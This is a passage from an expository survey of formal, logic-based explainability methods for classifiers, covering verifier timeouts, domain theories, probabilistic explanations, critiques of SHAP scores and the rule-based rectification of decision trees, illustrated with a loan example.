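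### When the verifier runs out of time

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that even distance-restricted explanations had been provably minimal only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. On larger networks, the verifier often times out, and the usual algorithm then keeps the feature in the explanation. De Palma et al. ran this algorithm on a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, allowing 60 seconds per query. After hours of computation per image, the verifier had found no counterexamples, so every pixel in the explanations was there because of a timeout.

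They propose letting undecided features vary while the program tests the remaining ones. This makes each region larger, so counterexamples are easier to find. The final explanation has two parts, the features for which the verifier found a counterexample and those that it could not decide. It guarantees the prediction only if both parts stay fixed. The next table shows averages over three images per data set, with ε = 0.25 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10:

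| Data set | Undecided pixels | With counterexample | Undecided | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | stay fixed | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| MNIST | may vary | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | stay fixed | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | may vary | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

The explanations were slightly longer but took much less time to compute, and they separated the pixels known to affect the prediction from the doubtful ones. But a counterexample is weaker evidence here than in VeriX, because it may also depend on changes to undecided features. In the paper's small example, a network with nine inputs, the verifier proves feature 8 irrelevant when the undecided feature 7 stays fixed, but finds a counterexample when feature 7 may also vary. Feature 8 is then labelled decisive, although the explanation may not need it.

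De Palma and colleagues also sped up the search with an algorithm called FaVeX. It starts with binary search but switches to testing one feature at a time after the verifier first fails on a single feature, because large batches of irrelevant features are then unlikely. It reuses the branch-and-bound splits from earlier queries. To find a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to being one in the previous query and changes only the newly added feature. On a network with 20 neurons, FaVeX explained an MNIST prediction in 21 seconds on average, compared with 65 for binary search and 183 for testing each pixel in turn. On the largest network, it still took over an hour per image.

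### Smaller networks and larger features

Another way to reduce the computation is to reason about a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) does this with abstraction-refinement, and Boumazouza and colleagues describe their own work as complementary to it. A program merges neurons to build a smaller network whose range of possible outputs covers that of the original. Any set of features that guarantees the prediction on the smaller network therefore also guarantees it on the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to free enough features, the program restores some detail and tries again.

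Explanations can also refer to parts of an image instead of individual pixels. A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes, and classifies the image by how similar they are. Such networks usually explain a decision by showing the closest matches, but the network may classify another image with the same closest matches differently. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) instead explains a decision by giving conditions on the network's internal values that are sufficient for the prediction. The resulting explanation can consist of a few prototypes, such as a bird's beak and wing, where a pixel-level explanation might list hundreds of pixels. However, the guarantee covers only the step from the internal values to the prediction, so it does not establish which pixels produced those values or whether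 a person would see the same resemblance.

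## Making explanations shorter and restricting them to realistic inputs

An abductive explanation must hold for every combination of values of the features it leaves free, which often makes it long. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, measured explanations of boosted trees on four data sets. Explanations for a spam filter with 57 features contained 12 or 13 of them on average. For a model that predicts income from 14 census features, the average was about five or seven, depending on the predicted class. Explanations for a model that sorts mushrooms by 22 features needed only three. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle four or five interacting variables, fewer than many explanations contain.

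A single prediction can also have many explanations, and a typical prediction on the German credit data has 59. Some features are included in explanations only to rule out inputs that never occur, such as a census record of an unmarried husband.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

With a domain theory, the solver ignores combinations of values that cannot occur. Suppose everyone who has repaid a loan earns more than 20. For the applicant with an income of 35, a permanent position and a repaid loan, this rule changes the explanations as follows:

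| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | {I, PP}, {I, R} | {I, PP}, {R} |
| Contrastive | {I}, {PP, R} | {I, R}, {PP, R} |

The repaid loan is now sufficient on its own, because it implies an income over 20, and the tree accepts everyone who has both. But changing only the income can no longer lead to a refusal, because the tree refuses people with a repaid loan only if they earn 20 or less, and the rule excludes such people.

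Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove in general that every abductive explanation computed without a domain theory contains one computed with it that is the same size or smaller, because the theory leaves fewer inputs that could break the explanation. Every contrastive explanation computed with the theory contains one computed without it, because fewer possible inputs of another class remain. Some contrastive explanations disappear altogether when the theory is added. Each abductive explanation is still a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

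Yu and colleagues extract the rules from the training data. Their program removes the class column and treats each value of each feature as a class to predict from the other features. A MaxSAT solver then lists short if-then rules that hold in every row, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". With each rule limited to at most four conditions and a conclusion, the program found nearly 2,000 rules per data set on average. It took less than 30 seconds on 59 of 62 data sets.

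The next table shows the average size of the smallest explanation of each kind, before and after adding the rules:

| Data set | Abductive, decision list | Abductive, boosted trees | Contrastive, decision list | Contrastive, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 1.1 → 2.1 |
| Compas | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.1 → 1.2 |
| Lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 1.4 | 1.0 → 2.0 |
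| Recidivism | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.7 |

Without the rules, changing a single feature was almost always enough to alter a decision list's prediction, but many of these changes were unrealistic. In extreme cases, the smallest contrastive explanation grew from one feature to 14 or 15 with the rules. The longer explanations are more useful because a person could in principle make the changes they describe.

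The shorter abductive explanations describe the data as well as the model, so they can mislead readers about how the model works. Yu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of the features a, b and c are 1. Suppose that a and b are always 1 in the data when c is 0. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, {c} is then an abductive explanation for class 1. A reader who took this as a description of the classifier would wrongly conclude that c = 0 counts towards class 1, when in the model it counts against it.

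The rules can also be wrong. On unseen data, each rule held for 99% of cases on average, but there were nearly 2,000 rules, so an ordinary person could still break several. The guarantee does not cover anyone who breaks a rule the explanation depends on. Yu and colleagues therefore also use the deletion algorithm to remove every rule the explanation doesn't need, leaving a few that the user can inspect.

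A domain theory can also make some explanations redundant. If everyone who has repaid a loan has a permanent position, then {I, R} covers only people whom {I, PP} already covers. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring such constraints can cause an explosion in the number of redundant explanations. They discard the redundant ones by comparing coverage, the set of inputs each explanation applies to.

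### Ranges instead of exact values

The explanation {I, R} for the applicant with an income of 35 covers only people who earn exactly 35. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces each exact value vⱼ with a set of values Eⱼ that contains it, such that

for every input x: if xⱼ is in Eⱼ for all j in X, then κ(x) = c,

and no Eⱼ can be made larger. On the loan tree, {I, R} becomes "an income over 20 and a repaid loan", and {I, PP} becomes "an income over 30 and a permanent position". These explanations have as many features as before, but they apply to far more people. They also tell the applicant how far their income could fall before the guarantee ends.

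The original method widens each range in small steps and calls the solver after each one. This takes many calls, but larger steps can overshoot the limit and leave the range narrower than it could be. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) instead has the solver find the limit directly. On the loan tree, the solver would find that 20 is the highest income below 35 at which the tree refuses someone with a repaid loan, so the range would start just above 20.

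The order of the features matters here too, because widening one range as far as possible can prevent the others from being widened. Suppose a model accepts anyone whose two scores, each between 0 and 10, add up to at least 10, and an applicant scores 8 on both. Widening the first score's range as far as possible gives "at least 2", but the second score must then stay at 8 or more. Rocha Filho and colleagues' Twostep method first widens each range part of the way, then widens each as far as possible. If the first step goes halfway, the method ends with "at least 3.5" and "at least 6.5", which covers 42% more score combinations. Rocha Filho and colleagues report that, in their tests on 12 data sets, Twostep's explanations covered up to 73% more instances but took 56% longer to compute.

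### Guarantees that hold with high probability

A probabilistic explanation can leave out more features because it tolerates some exceptions. A set X is sufficient with probability δ if

P(κ(z) = c, given that zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X) ≥ δ,

where z is a random input. Suppose 90% of the bank's applicants have a permanent position, half have repaid a loan, and all three features are independent. The tree accepts an applicant with an income of 35 unless both other conditions fail, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Income alone is therefore sufficient with a probability of 95%.

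That figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If all combinations were equally likely, the probability would be only 75%. If nobody without a permanent position had ever repaid a loan, it would be 90%. Much of the theory assumes independent features, often with every combination equally likely, although this gives weight to unrealistic inputs. Using a data set avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only the people in it. A distribution centred on the instance being explained needs no data set, but the guarantee then mainly covers inputs similar to that instance.

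Class imbalance can make probabilistic explanations meaningless. If a model refuses 96% of all applicants, the empty set of features counts as an explanation for every refusal at the 95% level.

Because fixing an extra feature can lower the probability, dropping features one at a time can leave unnecessary ones behind. For the refused applicant with an income of 25 and no repaid loan, the empty set is sufficient at δ = 0.55. But if the deletion algorithm tries to free R first, it keeps R because the probability of a refusal with only I and PP fixed is 0.5. It then frees PP and I and returns {R}. A second pass would remove R, but in some other models, no single feature can be dropped even though two can be dropped together.

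Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, accept sets from which no single feature can be dropped. For decision trees, a program can find such a set in polynomial time by adding up path probabilities. In their experiments, the sets were usually truly minimal. For neural networks, finding a smallest probabilistic explanation is much harder than satisfiability, because even checking one candidate involves counting inputs.

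### Explaining the whole model, or adding weights

Like Bassan and colleagues, Koriche and Bounia score a set of features by the probability that it preserves the class, averaged over all instances. But they look for the highest-scoring set of at most k features instead of requiring a given probability. On the loan tree, again with all twelve kinds equally likely, the best single feature is income, with a score of 0.71, and the best pair is income and repayment, with 0.92.

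A program could build such a set by repeatedly adding the feature that raises the score most, but it might miss features that matter only in combination. For example, if a model predicts 1 exactly when two yes/no features differ, and both values of each are equally likely, knowing only one feature doesn't help predict the class. Koriche and Bounia therefore write the classifier as a weighted sum of products of functions of single features, known as a Fourier expansion. A large weight on a product of two features means that they interact.

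The algorithm only needs to query the model, and with high probability it finds a set of k features whose score is within a chosen ε of the best. For neural networks, it found the best set more often than the one-feature-at-a-time method did, especially for larger k. However, it assumes that features are independent, and its running time grows exponentially with k, so it suits only short explanations. A set with a high average score can also explain little for some people.

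A list of features does not show which of them raised the model's output and which lowered it. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) address this with a linear explanation that gives non-zero weights to at most k features and must reproduce the model's output exactly for the instance being explained. In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. A low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11.

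This explanation is approximate for any other applicant. Koriche and colleagues fit the weights to inputs sampled around the instance, with larger values of a parameter σ keeping the samples closer to it. They prove that the explanation's error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the error of the fit. With four features (k = 4), this factor is 16 when all inputs are equally likely (σ = 0) and about 1.2 at σ = 3. But at σ = 3, each feature keeps its original value about 95% of the time, so the tighter bound covers a much smaller neighbourhood.

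### Guaranteeing the model's confidence

An ordinary abductive explanation guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. In the earlier example with two boosted trees, someone with an income over 30 and a repaid loan has a total of 0.6. Income alone explains the acceptance, but that explanation also covers people with an income over 30 and no repaid loan, whose total is only 0.1.

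Chagas and colleagues have the solver compute this lowest total for any explanation, then convert it to a confidence between 0 and 1. They also let the user set a minimum total. In the example, a minimum of 0.3 means the explanation must include the repaid loan. The deletion algorithm still works because fixing another feature can lower a probability but never the lowest total.

The gap between a prediction's confidence and what its explanation guarantees was large. The table shows averages for one of the two classes in each data set, with the minimum set at 75% of the instance's own total:

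| Data set | Confidence in the prediction | Ordinary explanation | With the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.87 | 0.58 guaranteed, 4.9 features | 0.84 guaranteed, 6.7 features |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.52 guaranteed, 13.3 features | 0.89 guaranteed, 19.1 features |

An explanation with 19 features is long for a reader, although Chagas and colleagues call the increase modest because six extra features are only about 10% of Spambase's 57. For 1% to 34% of predictions, depending on the data set and class, the program found an explanation of the same size with a better guarantee. The confidence is the model's own estimate, so a proof that it stays high does not show that the prediction is correct.

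### Asking follow-up questions

Letting users narrow the question can also avoid long or unrealistic explanations. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that represents decision-tree paths, facts about a person and the user's own conditions as linear constraints. Users can add or withdraw a condition and see how the answer changes. For example, they can require that age never decrease or that birthplace stay the same. The answers are also constraints, so users can build on them in the next question.

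In one demonstration, the user asks REASONX what would move a point from class 0 to class 1, and it returns two regions. If the user then holds the second feature constant, the first must fall from 1,100 to a value above 466 and at most 1,004. Holding the first feature constant instead gives no solution, which proves that changing the second feature alone cannot move the point to class 1.

The user can also leave some facts about a person unspecified, or compare two models. State and colleagues trained one tree on each half of the Adult data to imitate retraining. For one person, a capital gain just above 5,095.5 was enough to change the first tree's prediction, but the second tree required more than 5,119. Someone who followed advice based on the first tree might therefore still get the old prediction after retraining.

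REASONX's reasoning is exact only for decision trees. For other models, it uses a tree trained to imitate them, so the reliability of its answers depends on how closely the tree matches the model. One such tree, with three levels, matched a boosted model's predictions on 92% of held-out cases. On the remaining 8%, REASONX would correctly explain the tree's prediction, but that prediction would differ from the boosted model's.

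### Evidence from users

User studies of abductive explanations appear to be rare. Yu and colleagues describe their shorter explanations as "presumably easier to interpret by humans", but they measured only size, running time and correctness. Chagas and colleagues measured size and confidence, also without testing the explanations on people. There is more evidence about related kinds of explanation. State and colleagues cite studies in which decision rules helped developers and domain users, and Koriche and colleagues cite experiments that support concise explanations. These findings do not show whether a minimal set of features with a proof helps people more than, say, the path through a decision tree.

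*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested whether more correct explanations help people understand an AI, using explanations that score parts of the input by importance. The 200 participants saw explanations of how a simulated AI classified artificial time series, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. The explanations were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, and participants had to predict the AI's decisions. Fewer people predicted accurately when the explanations were less correct, but not every difference in correctness affected understanding. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

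## Testing feature-importance scores against logical explanations

Most people who want a prediction explained use tools that involve no solver. Three of the best known, LIME, SHAP and Anchors, query the model without examining how it works inside. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes all three. LIME approximates the model with a linear one and reports a weight for each feature. SHAP also scores each feature, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Anchors, which Wu and colleagues compared with VeriX, instead selects a set of features as the explanation.

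An Anchors rule is the easiest of the three to check, because it means that some features are enough for the prediction. Suppose the rule for why the loan tree accepted the applicant with an income of 35 uses only the income. A single solver query can look for someone with the same income whom the tree refuses, and it finds one with neither a permanent position nor a repaid loan. This counterexample shows that the rule doesn't always hold, but Anchors is only meant to find rules that hold with high probability. With the mix of applicants assumed earlier for probabilistic explanations, this rule is right 95% of the time. A user who reads it as "if the income is 35, the bank accepts" would be wrong about the other 5%.

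Ignatiev and colleagues began validating such explanations with solvers in 2019. According to Marques-Silva, a growing number of results since then have shown that such tools produce unsound explanations. Wu and colleagues tested Anchors explanations without a solver, by replacing image backgrounds, and most of those explanations also failed.

LIME and SHAP scores don't identify a set of features sufficient for a prediction, so a solver cannot refute them in the same way. But a solver can determine which features are relevant, meaning that they occur in at least one abductive explanation, and researchers can compare the scores with that result. Since 2023, Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have used this comparison to argue that SHAP scores mislead people even when computed exactly.

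### What a Shapley value measures

A game in this sense consists of players and a function v that gives every set of players a value. For SHAP, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the instance and the others vary. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

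where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order of all the features, exactly those in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change in v when feature i joins the features already fixed.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recounts that Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four properties. One is that the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, and another is that any feature that never changes v has a score of zero.

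The loan applicant with an income of 25, a permanent position and a repaid loan is accepted, which counts as an output of 1, while refusal counts as 0. If the twelve kinds of applicant are equally likely, the average output is 5/12, or 0.42. The scores are 0.36 for the repaid loan, 0.19 for income and 0.03 for the permanent position. They add up to 0.58, the difference between this applicant's output and the average. The permanent position is irrelevant to this decision, but its score is above zero because having one raises the average from 5/12 to 1/2 when nothing else is fixed. Once income or repayment is fixed, it makes no difference.

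### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

Here the irrelevant feature at least came last. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a decision tree for which it comes first. The tree has four features with values 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. The instance has all four features at 0, so its class is 0. As long as features 2, 3 and 4 stay at 0, the class stays 0 whatever happens to feature 1, so {2, 3, 4} is the only abductive explanation and feature 1 is irrelevant. Its Shapley value comes from eight sets:

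| Already fixed | Average output | After fixing feature 1 | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| one of the others (3 sets) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 each |
| two of the others (3 sets) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 each |
| all three others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted changes add up to 0.172. The same calculation gives −0.120 for each of the other features, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

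Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every non-constant function of four such features, 65,534 in all, at each of its 16 inputs. They report the share of functions for which a problem occurs at one input or more. Dividing their counts by the number of instances gives much lower figures:

| Problem | Functions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
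| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

### Should importance follow relevance?

These results count against SHAP only if a feature's importance should be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends this premise by quoting a 2010 paper that promoted Shapley values by saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. "No influence" could mean either that the feature is irrelevant or that it never changes the average output. The mathematical property uses the second meaning, and feature 1 changes the average output for seven of the eight sets. The scores therefore satisfy the property, and the 2010 paper described it too loosely.

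One reply to the critics is that the scores measure something different. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes Shapley values as dividing up the change in the prediction between knowing none of the feature values and knowing all of them. In the four-feature tree, that change is from 3/16 to 0. Feature 1 raises the expected output and the other three together lower it by more, so on this reading the tree outputs 0 in spite of feature 1.

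Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reading, arguing that feature 1 plays no role in keeping the class at 0 or in changing it. The claim that it plays no role in changing the class is doubtful. Setting feature 2 to 1 changes the class only because feature 1 is 0. If feature 1 were 1, no change to the other features would affect the class. In a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, feature 1 would belong to the support, the features that must keep their old values for the change to work. The definition of relevance doesn't capture this role because a contrastive explanation lists only the features that change.

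Ordinary linear models are enough to show the difference between the two questions. In these models, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. An applicant with exactly the average income therefore gets a score of zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it, even if a slightly lower income would have meant a refusal. That zero is correct for an analyst who asks why this applicant's result differs from the average, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know what the decision depended on. Many people read SHAP scores as if they showed the latter.

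A second reply is that the counterexamples are artificial. The published version of the paper, *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), uses the example of a college that predicts how many activities each student takes up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student and 0, 4 or 7 for everyone else, depending on household and field of study. Marques-Silva and Huang say they chose the numbers to make honours status score zero, although it alone decides whether the prediction is 1. For an honours student in the sciences, the field of study scores −0.5.

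*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) adds examples with continuous inputs and outputs, including one in which small changes to the input can cause only small changes to the output. These examples, also built by hand, prove that smoothness does not prevent the problem, but they do not show how often it occurs in trained models. The count over four-feature functions does not show this either, because it weights every possible function equally, and most of those look nothing like a trained model.

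Few direct replies to the counterexamples seem to have been published. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence, that SHAP has contributed to scientific discoveries and that the original paper had been cited more than 34,000 times by May 2025. They respond, correctly, that popularity cannot establish rigour. They also want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. A conclusion needs this if researchers took a score as proof that a feature decided the outcome, rather than as the feature's share of the prediction's difference from the average.

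### A game built on sufficient sets

The critics themselves no longer blame Shapley values. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), they locate the fault in the function v and replace it with a simpler one:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

If a program fixes the features one at a time in a random order, exactly one feature turns an insufficient set of fixed features into a sufficient one. A feature's new score is the share of orders in which it does so. Political scientists have measured voting power this way since the 1950s, by calculating how often a committee member turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

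In the four-feature tree, feature 1 now scores zero and the others score 1/3 each. These are the old and new scores for two accepted loan applicants, both with a permanent position and a repaid loan:

| Applicant | Score | Income | Permanent position | Repaid loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 25 | SHAP | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Income 25 | new | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Income 35 | SHAP | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
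| Income 35 | new | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Under the new game, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also do not depend on the numbers assigned to the classes, unlike an average output, which is meaningless for classes such as "accept", "refuse" and "refer" until someone numbers them.

But the new scores discard some information. For the applicant with an income of 35, SHAP rates the repaid loan about twice as high as the permanent position, because a repaid loan also secures acceptance at incomes between 20 and 30. The new scores for these two features are equal because either one forms a sufficient set with income. The new game also treats a set with one rare counterexample the same as a set that guarantees almost nothing.

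No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the new scores. The tool nuSHAP estimates them by sampling random orders of the features and checking sets of features for sufficiency. For complex models, even one check can take too long, so nuSHAP then checks only a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven data sets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small iris flower data set, about 0.7 and 0.5 on two others, below 0.45 on seven, and 0 on MNIST. The researchers describe this as "essentially no correlation", which fits MNIST but not the iris data. The comparison cannot show which ranking is better, since the two tools measure different things.

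### Explanations from a sample

Checking a sample also works for ordinary abductive explanations, and it needs no access to the model's internals. The definition stays the same except that "for every input x" becomes "for every input x in the sample". Cooper and Amgoud introduced the idea, and *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez, 2025) presents faster algorithms for it.

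Each record with a different class directly supplies a weak contrastive explanation, namely the features on which it differs from the instance. Suppose a bank wants to explain why it accepted the applicant with an income of 35, and its sample contains four refused applicants:

| Refused applicant | Differs in | Abductive explanations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Income 15, no position, no repaid loan | I, PP, R | {I}, {PP}, {R} |
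| Income 25, position, no repaid loan | I, R | {I}, {R} |
| Income 15, position, repaid loan | I | {I} |
| Income 35, no position, no repaid loan | PP, R | {I, PP}, {I, R} |

After each record, the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sets in the middle column. They agree with the tree only after the fourth record. Before that, every explanation is too short, and a bank with only the first two records would tell the applicant that a repaid loan guarantees acceptance.

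Using a sample therefore makes abductive explanations less certain than contrastive ones. A sample-based contrastive explanation is always supported by a real record, although a later record may show that a smaller change is enough. A sample-based abductive explanation is guaranteed only for inputs in the sample, so a single new record can refute it.

To find one abductive explanation, the algorithm starts with all features fixed and, for each record of another class, counts the fixed features on which that record differs from the instance. It then frees each feature in turn unless doing so would bring any record's count to zero. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the table, while that of Cooper and Amgoud's method grows with the square of the number of features. Finding a smallest explanation is still NP-hard.

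Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their algorithms on 30 data sets with 1,000 to more than a million records and 10 to 250 features. Listing all the contrastive explanations took more than 250 seconds on seven of the data sets, and almost nine hours on the slowest. With that list, the program needed at most 71 seconds to find an abductive explanation.

These tests explained the class labels recorded in the data, which may differ from the predictions of a model trained on that data. In the paper's example, a decision tree learned from seven records uses only feature 1. The same records also yield {2, 4} as an abductive explanation, but the tree assigns a different class to some inputs that share the instance's values for features 2 and 4. Explaining the tree requires a sample labelled with the tree's predictions.

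The tests also treated two values as equal only if they were identical, so hardly any record can contradict an explanation that includes a numerical feature such as income. Bassan and colleagues' averages over a data set have the same problem. Grouping incomes into bands makes more records comparable, but the explanation then depends on the choice of boundaries.

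## Correcting a classifier with an expert's rule

The bank employee in CRIL's scenario wants the loan tree to refuse everyone with an income of 30 or less. The bank could add the applicant with an income of 25 to the training data, labelled "refuse", and retrain the tree. But Coste-Marquis and Marquis point out that the new tree may still accept this applicant, because a learning algorithm fits the data as a whole and one example has little effect. Suppose the applicant falls into a leaf with 30 accepted applicants and ten refused ones, and a depth limit prevents the algorithm from splitting it. An eleventh refusal doesn't change the majority, so the tree still accepts the applicant. Retraining can also change decisions that nobody questioned, and it is impossible if the bank no longer has the training data.

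Rectification changes the model directly. *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings* (Coste-Marquis and Marquis, 2021) introduced it for classifiers written as logical formulas over yes/no conditions. The expert supplies a formula T that links features to classes, usually one or more rules such as "if the income is at most 30, refuse". The corrected classifier must follow T and otherwise behave as before.

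### Six postulates and a formula

Six postulates make this precise:

1. The result is still a classifier, so it gives every input exactly one answer.
2. If the original model already complies with T on an input, its answer for that input stays the same.
3. The result complies with T on every input.
4. If T as a whole is contradictory, the model does not change.
5. Rewriting the model or T in a logically equivalent form makes no difference.
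6. Only what the model and T imply about features and classes matters, so auxiliary variables have no effect.

A classifier complies with T on an input if it assigns every class that T implies for that input. If T implies nothing about the input, or T's rules contradict each other on it, any answer complies.

With two classes, only one corrected classifier satisfies all six postulates, because they determine its answer for every input. If T requires a class for an input, the third postulate determines the answer. If T leaves the class open or contradicts itself, the original answer complies, so the second postulate preserves it.

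When a classifier assigns several labels, more than one correction can satisfy the postulates. Suppose a model refuses an applicant both a loan and a credit card. If a rule requires the bank to grant the loan, the postulates allow a correction that also grants the card. One of the operators in the 2021 paper avoids this by changing as few labels as possible.

For two classes, Coste-Marquis and Marquis give a formula for the result. Let T₁ be T with the class set to "accept", which is true for the inputs that T allows the model to accept. Let T₀ be the same for "refuse". Then

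new = (old and not (T₀ and not T₁)) or (T₁ and not T₀).

The part "T₀ and not T₁" covers the inputs that T requires the model to refuse, and "T₁ and not T₀" covers those it must accept. For a single rule with conditions φ, the formula becomes much simpler, as Audemard and colleagues show in their 2025 paper on distillation:

- "if φ, refuse" gives new = old and not φ;
- "if φ, accept" gives new = old or φ.

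### Correcting the loan tree

The employee's rule refuses anyone with an income of at most 30, so the corrected tree accepts an applicant exactly when

I > 30 and (PP or R).

The rule covers eight of the twelve kinds of applicant, but the tree already refused six of those eight. The decision changes only for the other two, applicants who earn between 20 and 30 and have repaid a loan, with or without a permanent position.

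To build the new tree, a program replaces each accepting leaf with a small tree that accepts if I > 30 and refuses otherwise. The loan tree has three accepting leaves, and each replacement adds two nodes, so the tree grows from 11 nodes to 17. All three new tests are unnecessary because the tree's first test already checks whether the income is over 30. Removing them brings the tree back to 11 nodes. Every leaf on the branch for incomes of 30 or less now refuses, so the program can replace the whole branch with a single leaf. CRIL reports a final size of seven nodes.

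The bank could get the same decisions by checking the employee's rule first and running the old tree only on applicants with higher incomes. This would work for any classifier, including a neural network. But rewriting the tree produces another ordinary decision tree, so the fast methods for explaining and verifying trees still apply.

Rectifying a general circuit takes time proportional to the combined size of the model and T. Rectifying a decision tree takes polynomial time if T is also written as a tree. A program rectifies a random forest by rectifying each tree separately. All the trees then vote for the required class on inputs the rule covers, and vote as before on all others.

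For boosted trees, Coste-Marquis and Marquis propose converting the model into a weighted forest and rectifying each tree in the same way. The method needs an adjustment for rules that require acceptance, because some of the converted trees have negative weights. For example, the conversion turns a boosted tree with leaves of +1 and −1 into two trees with weights 1 and −1. If both output 1, the total is zero, but acceptance requires a positive total. To fix this, the trees with negative weights can output 0 on inputs covered by the rule. This works if at least one tree has a positive weight.

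The *Rectification* page of PyXAI's documentation says that the library can rectify only decision trees and random forests with two classes. PyXAI's *Release Notes*, up to version 2.0.0, list no extension to boosted trees.

### Rules that conflict

Coste-Marquis and Marquis illustrate conflicting rules with another bank employee, Alice, whose model refuses a customer called Bob. Bob has a low income and no debts, and has repaid a previous loan. The model accepts customers who have a high income and have not repaid a loan, as well as customers who have a low income and debts. Alice supplies two rules:

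- If a customer has a low income and no debts, accept.
- If a customer has not repaid a previous loan, refuse.

The table shows how these rules change the model's decisions:

| Low income | Repaid a loan | Debts | Original model | Alice's rules | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | accept | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | accept | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse | none applies | refuse |
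| no | yes | yes | refuse | none applies | refuse |
| yes | no | no | refuse | conflict | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | accept | refuse | refuse |
| yes | yes | no (Bob) | refuse | accept | accept |
| yes | yes | yes | accept | none applies | accept |

The corrected model accepts exactly those customers who have a low income and have repaid a loan. Both rules apply to a customer with a low income, no repaid loan and no debts, but they require opposite decisions. The corrected model keeps the original decision, which was to refuse this customer.

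If Alice entered her rules one at a time, the outcome would depend on their order, because each correction overrides the earlier ones. If she entered the acceptance rule last, the model would accept this customer. PyXAI's users face this problem because its command takes a single rule. They can detect it beforehand by using a solver to check whether any possible input satisfies the conditions of two rules that require different classes.

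The corrected model also refuses everyone with a high income, which no bank would want. The original model already refused high-income customers who had repaid a loan, and none of Alice's rules covers them. Her second rule then made the model refuse the only high-income customers it had accepted. Rectification guarantees that the model follows the rules the expert states, but it can't add rules the expert forgot.

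### Turning an explanation into a rule

An expert who disagrees with a prediction may not have a rule ready, but an abductive explanation can provide the rule's conditions, because it describes a group of inputs that the model classifies the same way. CRIL demonstrates this with a decision tree trained on the COMPAS data, which record whether defendants reoffended within two years. The tree classified 65% of the test cases correctly. It wrongly predicted that one person would not reoffend, and PyXAI's explanation was that the person had no prior offences, had a value of 0 for a feature called "score factor", and was not under 25.

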